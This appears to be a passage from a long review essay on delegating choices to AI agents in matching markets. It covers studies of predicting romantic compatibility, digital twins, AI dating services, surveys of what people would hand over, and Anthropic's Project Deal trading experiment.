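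Prices recovered most of the lost welfare in the simulation. When customers can show how much a job matters to them by offering more money, most pairs of customers and contractors don't need to exchange messages. Krishnan and Imas estimate that the number of interactions then grows in proportion to the number of participants rather than to its square. With 1,000 people on each side, that means a few thousand interactions instead of about a million.

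Prices work better for hiring a plumber than for finding a partner. Where people can't or won't use prices, a platform could limit the number of messages, or let each side send a few signals of special interest, as in Ashlagi and colleagues' protocol. It could also have each agent report its principal's preferences once and then match everyone centrally, which avoids the flood of messages.

### Agents that take part in a matching mechanism

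Central matching works as intended only if the agents report preferences sensibly. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language-model agents either negotiate freely or take part in a standard matching mechanism. The researchers framed the same kinds of problem in three ways: as a labour market, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation, so formal rules were still useful even though the agents could talk with very little effort.

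The agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people have in comparable experiments, both under deferred acceptance and under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a variant that makes some participants better off than the original does. Under deferred acceptance, participants on the proposing side can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but people often fail to see this or don't trust it.

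In top trading cycles, participants exchange places around closed loops until no more trades are possible. This mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, while the efficiency-adjusted variant isn't. Yet the agents weren't always more honest under top trading cycles. An agent that tells the truth when lying would help its principal may get the principal a worse match, although its honesty may make the market work better for everyone else. Before relying on an agent, a principal may therefore want to know how it behaves under the particular mechanism.

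Hoshino and colleagues' agents had to take part, whereas real people can decline. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that humans would, or those told nothing about who would do the matching. The study examines whether jobseekers expect more competition when AI does the matching. If that explains the difference, they may stay away because they expect more applicants, whether or not they could describe the job they want.

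## Studies of how well data about people predict their choices and matches

Liang's theorem matters for real searches only if compatibility depends on many attributes that don't reduce to a few, and if AI representations of people contain substantial errors. Psychologists have tested the first condition for romantic partners by questioning people before they meet. Researchers who build AI models of individuals have tested the second by comparing each model's answers with the person's own.

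### Predicting attraction before a speed date

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) studied two groups of students, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One to two weeks before a speed-dating event, the students answered a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values and traits, and what they wanted in a partner. The questionnaire produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. Each student then had about twelve four-minute dates and rated their desire for each person they met.

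The researchers split each rating into parts due to the rater, the person rated, and the specific pair. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5, Maria gives her dates 6 on average, and Tom's dates give him 5.5 on average. Maria's rating of Tom should then be about 6.5, which is the event average plus 1 point because she rates people higher than most and 0.5 because he is slightly more popular. If she gives him 8, the remaining 1.5 points are specific to the pair.

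Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees, to predict each part from the questionnaires. The method can detect interactions that researchers haven't specified in advance, such as a trait that attracts only people with low self-esteem.

| Part of the rating | Share of all variation in desire | Share of that part predicted in advance |
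|---|---|---|
| How much a person likes others | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much others like that person | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Liking specific to the pair | about a third | −5% to 1% |

The rest of the variation is noise. A negative figure means the forecasts were worse than guessing the average for every pair. When the researchers trained their models on the first group and applied them to the second, the correlation between predicted and actual popularity was 0.26. The correlation for liking specific to the pair was about zero.

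These results suggest that questionnaires would give an agent very little help. When it searches on one person's behalf, it doesn't matter how easily that person likes people, so the questionnaires help only by predicting who is popular. Popularity accounts for about 40 per cent of the real differences in how much one person likes different dates. A forecast that correlates at 0.26 with popularity therefore correlates at only about 0.16 with that person's liking (0.26 × √0.4). By the earlier conversion, searching through 10,000 such forecasts is as useful as two or three meetings. The search would also send everybody to the same popular people, most of whom would have to say no.

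The method seems to work. It found interactions in artificial data that contained them, and it predicted 16 to 29 per cent of pair-specific liking from what the students reported just after each date. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which the students reported on the same form as their desire, so nobody could have used it to arrange the date. But the result shows that pair-specific liking isn't only noise.

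The students were also more alike than daters usually are. Nearly all were about 20, and Joel and colleagues expect age, religion and social background to predict some pair-specific liking in a more varied group. An agent could still help by ruling out people whose age or faith wouldn't suit the user.

### Couples who have already chosen each other

A four-minute speed date may be too short for compatibility to show. *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality* (Samantha Joel and colleagues, 2020) applied random forests to 43 datasets that followed 11,196 couples over time. People's judgements of the relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45 per cent of the variation in relationship quality at the start of a study and 18 per cent at the end. Individual characteristics, such as life satisfaction and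 a tendency to depression, predicted up to 21 per cent at the start and 12 per cent at the end.

Once the researchers knew how someone judged the relationship, neither individual characteristics nor anything the partner reported improved the prediction. Changes in quality over time were largely unpredictable. These results suggest that matching by questionnaire would work poorly, but they don't test it directly. Every couple had already met and chosen each other, so the data mostly excluded the badly matched pairs that a matchmaker would want to avoid.

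Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, found that one general factor captures most of the variation in 34 common relationship measures, which also makes the 45 per cent less impressive. Somebody who is happy with a relationship tends to answer every question about it favourably, so predicting happiness from those answers partly means predicting it from itself. Compatibility can still have many dimensions, just as the tenant's satisfaction with a flat is a single number that depends on rent, commute and quiet.

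### Whether people want what they say they want

In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel compared the ideals that the 2005 speed daters had reported in advance with whom they liked at the event. Those who said they cared more about looks or earning prospects were no more attracted than others to dates who were good-looking or had good earning prospects. Such stated ideals are the obvious thing to give a matchmaking agent as instructions.

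A much larger study has since found that ideals do matter, but not much. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner, or the person they most wanted to be with if they were single, on the same traits, and rated how strongly they felt about that person.

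Nearly everyone wants an honest and supportive partner, so people's ideals can seem to predict attraction simply because people with good qualities are widely liked. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average answer for each trait before measuring how well a partner fitted someone's ideals. The fit then had a standardised effect of 0.19 on romantic feelings, where 1 would mean it predicted them perfectly. When the researchers also accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideals, the effect of the participant's own ideals fell to 0.11, while the effect of the average ideals was 0.34. An agent would therefore have a more useful description of a good partner if it used what most people want instead of what its principal said.

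People also misjudge which traits matter to them. "A good listener" ranked fifth among the traits people said they wanted but 14th by how strongly it correlated with romantic feelings. "Smells good" rose from 15th on the first ranking to fourth on the second, and "a good lover" rose from joint 12th to first. This looks like a limit on how well people can articulate their preferences, though it may partly be that being in love makes people rate their partners more generously on such traits.

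A separate group of Americans stated their ideals about three and a half months before rating a partner or the person they most desired, which is closer to how an agent would use stated ideals. Among the 189 who had begun a relationship in the meantime, the fit between their earlier ideals and their new partner had an effect of 0.24 on how they felt about that partner. Among the 687 who were still single, the same effect for the person they most desired was 0.01. Eastwick and colleagues can't explain the difference, but they suggest that rejection may have changed some people's ideals, or that single people see a desired person as ideal only when a survey has just reminded them what their ideals are.

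All these figures probably overstate what an agent could achieve, because participants rated their partners' traits themselves, whereas an agent would have to rely on a profile or the other person's account. Eastwick and colleagues use 0.10 as a conservative estimate of the effect under those conditions.

### Distance from an ideal partner

Conroy-Beam and Buss think that ideals have more influence than this. In *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* (2016), they simulated the evolution of mate choice with seven rules for combining preferences. The rule they favour ranks candidates by their straight-line distance from the ideal across all traits, much as in Liang's model. They also studied real couples and found that people's partners were close to their ideals, especially if the people were themselves desirable.

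In *Do mate preferences influence actual mating decisions?*, Conroy-Beam also disputes the inference that ideals hardly affect behaviour because their measured effects look weak. People who want many things have to compromise on most of them, and single traits can have weak effects even when together they predict attraction well. For example, if attraction depended equally on 35 independent traits and nothing else, each trait would have a correlation of only 0.17 with attraction (1/√35), although all 35 together would predict it perfectly.

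Eastwick and colleagues calculated the same kind of distance in their own data, and it predicted romantic feelings fairly well, with an effect of −0.31. They object that distance mixes a person's own taste with what everybody likes. Suppose Ana's ideal partner scores 10 for kindness and 8 for religiousness, while Ben's scores 10 and 2. Chris scores 9 and 5, and Dan scores 4 and 5. Chris is 3.2 points from both ideals and Dan 6.7 from both, so the distances correctly predict that Ana and Ben prefer Chris. But the predictions would be the same if Ana and Ben swapped ideals.

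This objection is convincing about individual taste. It matters less to someone who just wants a good partner, since a kind and honest one is worth finding whether or not everyone else would agree. But a matchmaker can't match everybody with the same few people, so it needs to predict how liking differs from person to person, which is where the evidence for ideals is weakest.

### Why pair-specific liking is hard to predict

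One explanation is that compatibility depends on many attributes, each with a tiny effect. In the worldwide survey, a trait mattered slightly more to people who said they wanted it, with an average effect of 0.04. Thirty-five independent effects of that size would combine to about 0.24 (0.04 × √35), not far from the 0.19 that Eastwick and colleagues measured for all the traits together. Explaining half the variation in romantic feelings would take more than 300 independent attributes with effects of this size.

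That would be the kind of high-dimensional preference Liang has in mind. It would also explain why random forests found nothing in about 1,000 dates per group, since detecting hundreds of weak interactions would require far more data. Joel and colleagues compare the problem to genetics, where researchers needed very large samples to find the small effects of individual genes.

Another possibility is that the questionnaires left out the attributes that matter. They recorded what people said about themselves, but not their voice, their smell or whether they were funny in conversation. A handful of such attributes might account for much of the liking that the questionnaires failed to predict. The preference would then have few dimensions, but the agent would lack data on them, like an agent choosing a flat from listings that don't record noise. Video or recorded conversations might help the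 agent more than a longer questionnaire.

The figures could also be low because people's stated ideals poorly reflect the weights they actually use. In that case, 0.04 may understate how much the surveyed traits matter, and an agent might learn their importance from a person's past choices.

Another possibility is that compatibility doesn't exist until two people meet. A joke that goes well or a shared complaint about the room can change the rest of a date. Joel and colleagues think attraction may be more like an earthquake than a chemical reaction, in that even a good description of the starting conditions doesn't allow a forecast. There is some evidence that interactions also matter later in a relationship. *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation* (Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues, 2023) found that the way partners' emotions moved together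 during a pleasant conversation helped predict whether they would separate within two years. But only 17 of the 101 couples separated, and the same measures from an unpleasant conversation did not predict separation.

If compatibility arises only in this way, the dimension of the principal's preferences isn't the obstacle. The principal might want something simple, like an enjoyable evening, and no description of either person would reveal whether they will have one. Some pair-specific liking may also be luck. Each pair of students had only one date, so if the conversation happened to go well, the resulting liking counts as specific to the pair, even if it wouldn't happen again.

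The speed-dating study supports Liang less than it seems to, because it can't separate these explanations. More than 100 self-reported measures failed to predict who would especially like whom, but that isn't evidence that compatibility has more than 100 dimensions. These studies cover only romance, and the problem may be less severe for choosing a job or a plumber.

### What 85 per cent accuracy means

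The best-known evidence that AI can represent individuals comes from a 2024 study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent* incorrectly reported that the model's answers and the participants' were 85 per cent identical.

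The current version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency, the same adjustment used for the 85 per cent figure.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
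|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75 per cent on this scale. Predictions based on the interview close half the gap between that score and people's consistency with themselves, and predictions based on the interview and survey answers together close two thirds. That is still a real achievement, and a two-hour interview is not much to ask before an important choice.

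But the extra information didn't help predict choices that involved real money. In five economic games, in which people decided how much to share or whether to trust someone, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. An agent has to predict choices, so this failure may be more relevant to delegation than the success with attitudes.

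### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers often call AI models of individual people digital twins. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

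On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. The same language model scored 0.746 when given only demographic facts and 0.734 when given no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model was given only demographic facts. Newer models didn't do noticeably better, and the best setting Peng and colleagues tried reached a correlation of 0.23.

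The twins differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were on average closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models estimated people's personalities from their writing. Many of the estimates had a low average error simply because they stayed near typical values. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were also more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

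The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different abilities. Knowing the tastes people share helps an agent judge which flats its principal will like more than others, but it doesn't help the agent find one person among 10,000 representations, which requires knowing how people differ from each other. Peng and colleagues' correlations measure this second ability, one outcome at a time. If an AI representation captured every attribute relevant to compatibility with a correlation of 0.20, searching 10,000 of them would help only as much as meeting two or three people.

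Accuracy probably also depends on how close the questions are to the data. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64 for survey questions with ordered options, such as "a great deal", "some" and "hardly any". The correlation between participants' own answers two weeks apart was 0.76. The researchers gave the model the participants' answers to other questions in the same survey, leaving out any that overlapped too much. For one outcome in Peng and colleagues' studies, a feeling of lacking control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56.

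The errors in present AI representations are substantial, as Liang assumes, but their size isn't fixed. A matchmaker would first have to find out what predicts compatibility, but if it then asked people about that directly, it would probably do better than 0.20.

### Simulated meetings checked against real ones

If compatibility arises in conversation, an agent could try simulating it. *CogniPair* (2025) created AI twins of 551 people who had taken part in speed dating at Columbia University, had the twins go on simulated dates of eight turns, and compared their decisions with the real ones. According to *Cognibit* (2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, CogniPair was right 77.8 per cent of the time, while a simple score based on traits, interests and stated preferences was right 65.7 per cent of the time. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often always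 predicting "no" would have been right, which can be most of the time when few dates lead to a match.

The group's next study, *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was much more careful. It used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. The researchers built twins of 710 people from their questionnaires and other calls. They then had the twins of 355 pairs hold a first conversation, and compared the twins' ratings with the real people's.

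| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with how much the pair really liked each other |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Simulated conversation | 0.28 |
| Transcript of the real conversation, read by the same model | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from earlier calls | 0.33 |

The simulated conversation was nearly as informative as the real one, at least to a model that could only read the words. It still had a correlation of 0.16 with real liking after the researchers removed what the questionnaires and earlier ratings could predict. The correlation disappeared when they substituted another pair's simulated conversation.

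This doesn't necessarily contradict the speed-dating results. Each person appeared in only one of the 355 pairs, so Ye and colleagues couldn't separate liking specific to the pair from how friendly or likeable the two people were in general. Twins that chat warmly because their owners do would raise the correlation even if they didn't predict compatibility. A stricter test would have each twin meet the same dozen people as its owner and see whether it ranked them in the same order.

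The twins were also poor judges on their owners' behalf. They correctly identified which of the two people had liked the other more only 53 to 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 7, while people's averaged 6.0. Telling a twin how generously its owner usually rated people corrected the average, but the twin then relied too heavily on that information. Training twins to talk more like their owners didn't help either, and in a later test it made the predictions worse, partly because those twins kept repeating whole sentences.

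A small statistical model did help. It learned from other real calls how to combine a twin's post-conversation answers with its owner's questionnaire and past ratings, which raised the correlation for simulated conversations to 0.38. Ye and colleagues still recommend using twins only for suggestions that people confirm by meeting.

Simulation works less well when the outcome depends more on what each side does. In a pilot study with 1,030 pairs of negotiators, the same model's predictions of how much the negotiators liked each other had a correlation of 0.52 when based on the real negotiations, but only 0.16 when based on simulated negotiations between their twins. A simple calculation based on what was known about the people beforehand reached 0.23.

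## Deployed systems and surveys of what people hand over

Ye and colleagues advise using AI twins only to suggest people for their owners to meet. The AI dating services of 2026 mostly work the same way. The AI may suggest messages, recommend people or plan an evening, but users decide whether to go on a first or second date.

### What dating services leave to AI

The largest dating apps mostly use AI to advise users. Hinge offers AI suggestions for starting a conversation, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). Grindr's Edge, a $120-a-month subscription, rates the compatibility of profiles and recommends dates. Tinder's Chemistry feature uses personal questions and the photos on a user's phone to improve its recommendations, according to The Next Web's *Bumble’s AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026).

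Some newer dating services have an AI pick the match. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) covers three of them, Amata, Joey and Known, whose users talk to an AI matchmaker instead of swiping through profiles. Amata users who accept a proposed match pay $20, and the app plans the date. Known charges $15 and has no chat function, so people meet without first messaging in the app. In March 2026, Bumble announced a similar assistant, Bee, which it was still testing internally. Bee interviews users about their values and what they want from a relationship, then introduces two people with a summary of why they might suit each other.

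| What the AI does | Services | What users decide |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests what to write | Hinge | Whom to contact, what to send and whether to meet |
| Recommends people | Tinder's Chemistry, Grindr's Edge | Whom to contact and whether to meet |
| Picks a match and introduces the two people | Amata, Joey, Known, Bumble's Bee | Whether to meet |

The services in the last row have replaced searching with central matching. Under Shi's theory, central matching is advisable only when both sides can describe what they want, and these services are relying on a conversation to reveal more of that than a profile does.

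Marie Lansley talked to Known's matchmaking AI for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, personality, education and past relationships, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). Weeks later she received a match and a written explanation of why they might be compatible, but he wasn't her type and she didn't want to pay to meet him. One bad match is weak evidence that the conversation revealed too little, since even a good matchmaker will sometimes be wrong. Lansley told Axios that AI might still help her sift through the many candidates. That is a reasonable hope if she is willing to meet several of them, because even a poor score can produce a useful shortlist. At $15 to $20 a date, meeting ten people would cost $150 to $200.

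A better interview also wouldn't help when potential matches lie. Another dater told Marketplace about a man from Hinge who was shorter than he had said and didn't have the job he listed on his profile. An agent that understood her preferences perfectly could have picked him too.

The available figures on results come from the companies, and none of them measures compatibility. Amata arranges about 2,000 first dates a month, according to its spokesperson. Date Drop sends students a match every week. Its founder, Henry Weng, says in The Stanford Daily's *Date Drop returns following cease and desist* (2026) that it has reached more than 3,400 users, or roughly 70 per cent of Stanford's single undergraduates. Weng says that 58 per cent of users come back four weeks later. According to Founded, he has also claimed that Date Drop's matches lead to dates about ten times as often as those on the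 main swiping apps.

Even if that last figure is right, better matching may have little to do with it. Someone who gets one match a week has more reason to follow it up than someone who collects dozens by swiping, and two students at the same university can easily meet. A service could test the effect of matching by introducing some pairs at random, with the same kind of message, and asking everyone after the date whether they wanted a second one. Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Match Group (2026), which owns Tinder and Hinge, announced that a measure of conversations on Tinder had risen by 4 per cent in a year, but it attributed early signs of better engagement to its product changes in general.

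The spread of these features is not strong evidence of demand either. Revenue from dating apps fell worldwide in 2025 for the first time, and Bumble lost 11.5 per cent of its paying users that year, so the companies badly needed something new to offer. Shahidi and colleagues were right that AI would come early to dating, but it is used mainly to introduce people. That would be expected if partners are hard to describe, but also if people simply want to choose their own.

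### Using an agent and talking to someone else's

An agent that chats with possible partners needs people who are willing to chat with it. In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) measured the same people's willingness to use such an agent and to talk to someone else's. They analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, run in Russian and English in late 2025. Respondents saw mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them. In separate questions, they said how they would feel if the agent talked to a potential partner while they were away and if someone else's agent replied to them.

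The researchers' model implies roughly these answers:

| | Yes | Perhaps | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an agent talk for me | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Talk to someone else's agent | 12% | 28% | 60% |

About 41 per cent of respondents were more willing to use an agent than to talk to someone else's, and the reverse was true for only 2 per cent. Leshchikova and colleagues class a quarter of the sample as "asymmetric delegators". Nearly all of this group wanted to, or might, try an agent, but only 10 per cent would definitely talk to another person's.

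38 per cent of people would want to use an agent and 12 per cent would definitely talk to one, so if agents contacted people at random, both sides would be willing in only about 4 per cent of cases. Counting each "perhaps" as half a yes raises this to 13 per cent. A platform could do much better by sending agents only to people who don't mind them. Among the most receptive quarter of users, 39 per cent would definitely talk to one. A rule that people may use an agent only if they would talk to one would exclude about two thirds of likely users.

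The dimension of preferences doesn't easily explain this gap, because a person's taste in partners is the same whether they send an agent or receive one. Willingness to delegate also varied greatly among people who were all looking for a partner. It was somewhat higher among those whose matches rarely turned into conversations and those who felt bad about stalled matches, and lower among women. So people seem more willing to delegate a task when doing it themselves is going badly. But these are correlations from a single survey, and the agent would have held conversations, not chosen a partner.

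A second survey, of 2,894 users, is closer to a test of whether people want AI to judge compatibility. Among those who chose one of the listed answers, 80 per cent were interested in an AI-written description of how they and a match would fit together as a couple, and 62 per cent were interested in AI tips on what to write to a match. People may like to hear an AI's opinion on a possible partner and still not want it to speak for them. Their interest in a description also doesn't show that they would let it settle whether a match is right for them.

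All these answers are stated preferences about products that respondents had seen only in pictures. They volunteered through the app, and most completed the survey in Russian. The two main questions differed in wording, so part of the gap may come from the phrase "while you are away". Leshchikova and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with identical wording and randomly assigned roles.

### Trading second-hand goods in Project Deal

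In Anthropic's Project Deal in December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with one another. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

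The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one side and 7 meant unfair to the other. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

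Participants barely noticed the difference between the two models, rating their deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06). They also ranked the results of all four versions without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Some may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. But if people can't tell a better agent from a worse one when they see the results side by side, their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well an agent served them.

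Telling the agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. In the used-car experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, by contrast, people's instructions explained most of the variation in results and better models made little difference. This may be because Claude's interviews drew similar information out of everyone, whereas the people selling cars had to work out for themselves what to write. Project Deal was also small, and its agents traded many cheap items instead of one expensive one.

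Second-hand goods with stated prices are a favourable case for delegation. The seller's preference is essentially the lowest acceptable price, since a seller of a $12 lamp doesn't usually care who buys it. Buyers could name the things they wanted and the most they would pay for each. Mistakes cost little, and Anthropic supplied the money. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they traded with colleagues.

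Even so, one Claude agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already owned that snowboard. An agent can make this kind of mistake even when a person's preferences are simple.

The market also allows a small-scale comparison like the one between home sellers and home buyers, because the same people sold for a price and bought for a variety of reasons. If the dimensionality of preferences matters, they should be happier with their agents' sales than with their agents' purchases, after allowing for price. However, most purchases were probably too simple to make this a demanding test.

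### What people say they would hand over

In everyday use, people still mostly ask AI for help. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a usage study which found that more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT conversations concern matters outside work, mostly practical guidance, information and writing. For tasks that require an agent to act, such as booking travel or managing subscriptions, the survey relied on demonstrations of what agents can do, because conversation records don't yet show much of this. The number of conversations about a subject is also a poor measure of delegation, because someone who asks a chatbot which flat to rent still makes the decision.

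The survey asked people how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life. The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). The other six areas averaged between 1.93 and 2.26. People disagreed about personal finance, where 17 per cent wanted to hand over everything and 19 per cent wanted to hand over nothing.

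The ranking doesn't obviously follow the number of attributes. Travel came first, even though a trip involves price, times, connections, luggage, location and much else. People may find these attributes easy to list, or their choice of trip may depend mainly on price and time. The researchers didn't measure the dimension of any preference. They also chose the tasks to cover everyday life, without systematically varying their properties, and each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average.

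Trust predicted the answers far better than anything else respondents rated. With the other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 of a point more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 of a point less. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference, and neither did the task's importance for the person's long-term well-being or identity, or for people they cared about. The results on importance count somewhat against the idea that people keep tasks for themselves because the stakes are high.

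But holding trust constant can hide other causes. Somebody might not trust an agent to choose a home because they couldn't explain what they wanted, or because a mistake would be so expensive. The analysis would then attribute the effect of dimension or stakes to trust. The survey also gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of reasons to choose from, which included the consequences of errors, the personal nature of the activity and enjoyment of doing it themselves, but not difficulty explaining what they wanted. Respondents could write in other reasons, but adding that option would be an easy way to learn whether people see this as an obstacle.

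Respondents asked for help or collaboration in 66 per cent of usable answers and for the AI to do the task itself in 48 per cent, with some asking for both. The paper's abstract emphasises that people often wanted to keep some involvement, oversight or final authority, but respondents explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 9 per cent of answers. Many people may take a final say for granted, but the answers don't show how many.

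The sample was unusually comfortable with AI. All respondents had used it, and 62 per cent had a positive view of it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that the paper cites, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. The general public would therefore probably delegate less than these respondents. The paper's own survey also didn't cover dating or buying a home, so it can't show whether people treat those decisions differently from the nine areas it did cover.

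### Three reasons to keep a decision

Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose a "delegation spectrum" based on three properties of a decision. The first is how well people can specify their preference in advance. The second is how easily someone can verify the result against objective criteria, and the third is how much is at stake and whether the person can reverse the decision. An agent can check that a battery has the right voltage, for example, but not that a novel will move its reader. The researchers, who work at Spotify, rate eight decisions:

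| Decision | Preference specifiable? | Result verifiable? | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a non-stop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Choose family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
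| Find a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Pick something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Find a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they show how hard it is to separate the explanations. In every row, the rating for how easily the preference can be specified is the same as the rating for how easily the result can be verified. If people's delegation matched the last column exactly, nobody could tell which of the two mattered.

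The ratings don't quite fit the theory either. Lower stakes should make delegation easier, but the researchers would delegate more of the health insurance choice than of the briefing, even though the two are rated the same except that the insurance has higher stakes. The film and the dress have identical ratings, yet the researchers would delegate less of the choice of dress. People may care more about choosing their own clothes, or enjoy shopping for them, and the three properties cover neither reason.

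Being hard to specify is also different from having many dimensions. Insurance plans differ in dozens of ways, but the documents list most of them, while the choice of a film for tonight may depend only on the viewer's mood, which the viewer can't put into words. Abdollahpouri and colleagues even see handling long lists of requirements as a strength of agents, because people can't reliably keep track of many constraints, while an agent can combine what it remembers of past choices into a detailed model. If they are right, adding attributes might make people more willing to delegate, as long as the agent can learn them.

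### How to tell the explanations apart

A useful test changes one feature of a decision and leaves the rest alone. Each explanation implies a different change that should make people more willing to delegate:

| Why people keep the decision | What should make them delegate more |
|---|---|
| They can't describe what they want | An agent that learns from their past choices |
| They can't verify the result | An independent expert who checks it |
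| A mistake would be costly or permanent | Free cancellation or compensation |
| They enjoy choosing | Handing over only the tedious parts |
| They want the decision to be their own | A veto, even if they never use it |
| They distrust the agent or its owner | The same agent from someone with nothing to gain |

Some popular remedies would not help for this purpose because they change several things at once. A month's free trial of a flat would let the tenant discover the noise, check the agent's work and leave without much loss. If more people delegated as a result, any of the first three explanations could be right. A veto also has two effects, since it protects people from a bad or disloyal agent and keeps the decision in their hands. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing a veto with a guarantee that fully compensates for any mistake. People who still insist on the veto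 probably want more than protection from loss.

In the trading game by Zhu and colleagues, few players wanted to use the delegate again, although they had no preference to describe, could count what they gained and had little at stake. These conditions rule out some explanations in this setting, and a desire for control or distrust of the delegate fits the result better than high dimensionality does. Dimensionality may still matter when people choose a partner or a home, because they have to work out and describe what they want.

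Dating lets us compare choices that involve roughly the same preference but different stakes. Some people let an AI choose whom they meet for an evening, but none of the services above chooses a spouse for them. A disappointing date is easier to leave than a bad marriage, which would explain the difference even if the preference were equally hard to describe in both cases. But a date also gives people information that no profile contains, so they would have good reason to wait before committing even if divorce were easy.

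Another explanation for the same products is that people delegate the parts of dating they don't enjoy. Many users are tired of swiping, so they may be happy to give it up while keeping the part they look forward to. If so, people who like browsing profiles would refuse an AI matchmaker even when it finds them better dates. Users may also distrust the companies' incentives. An app that sells subscriptions loses two customers when it makes a lasting match, and one that charges per date earns more if people keep dating. Offering the same matchmaker for a fee that depends on a lasting relationship would show how much these incentives bother people.

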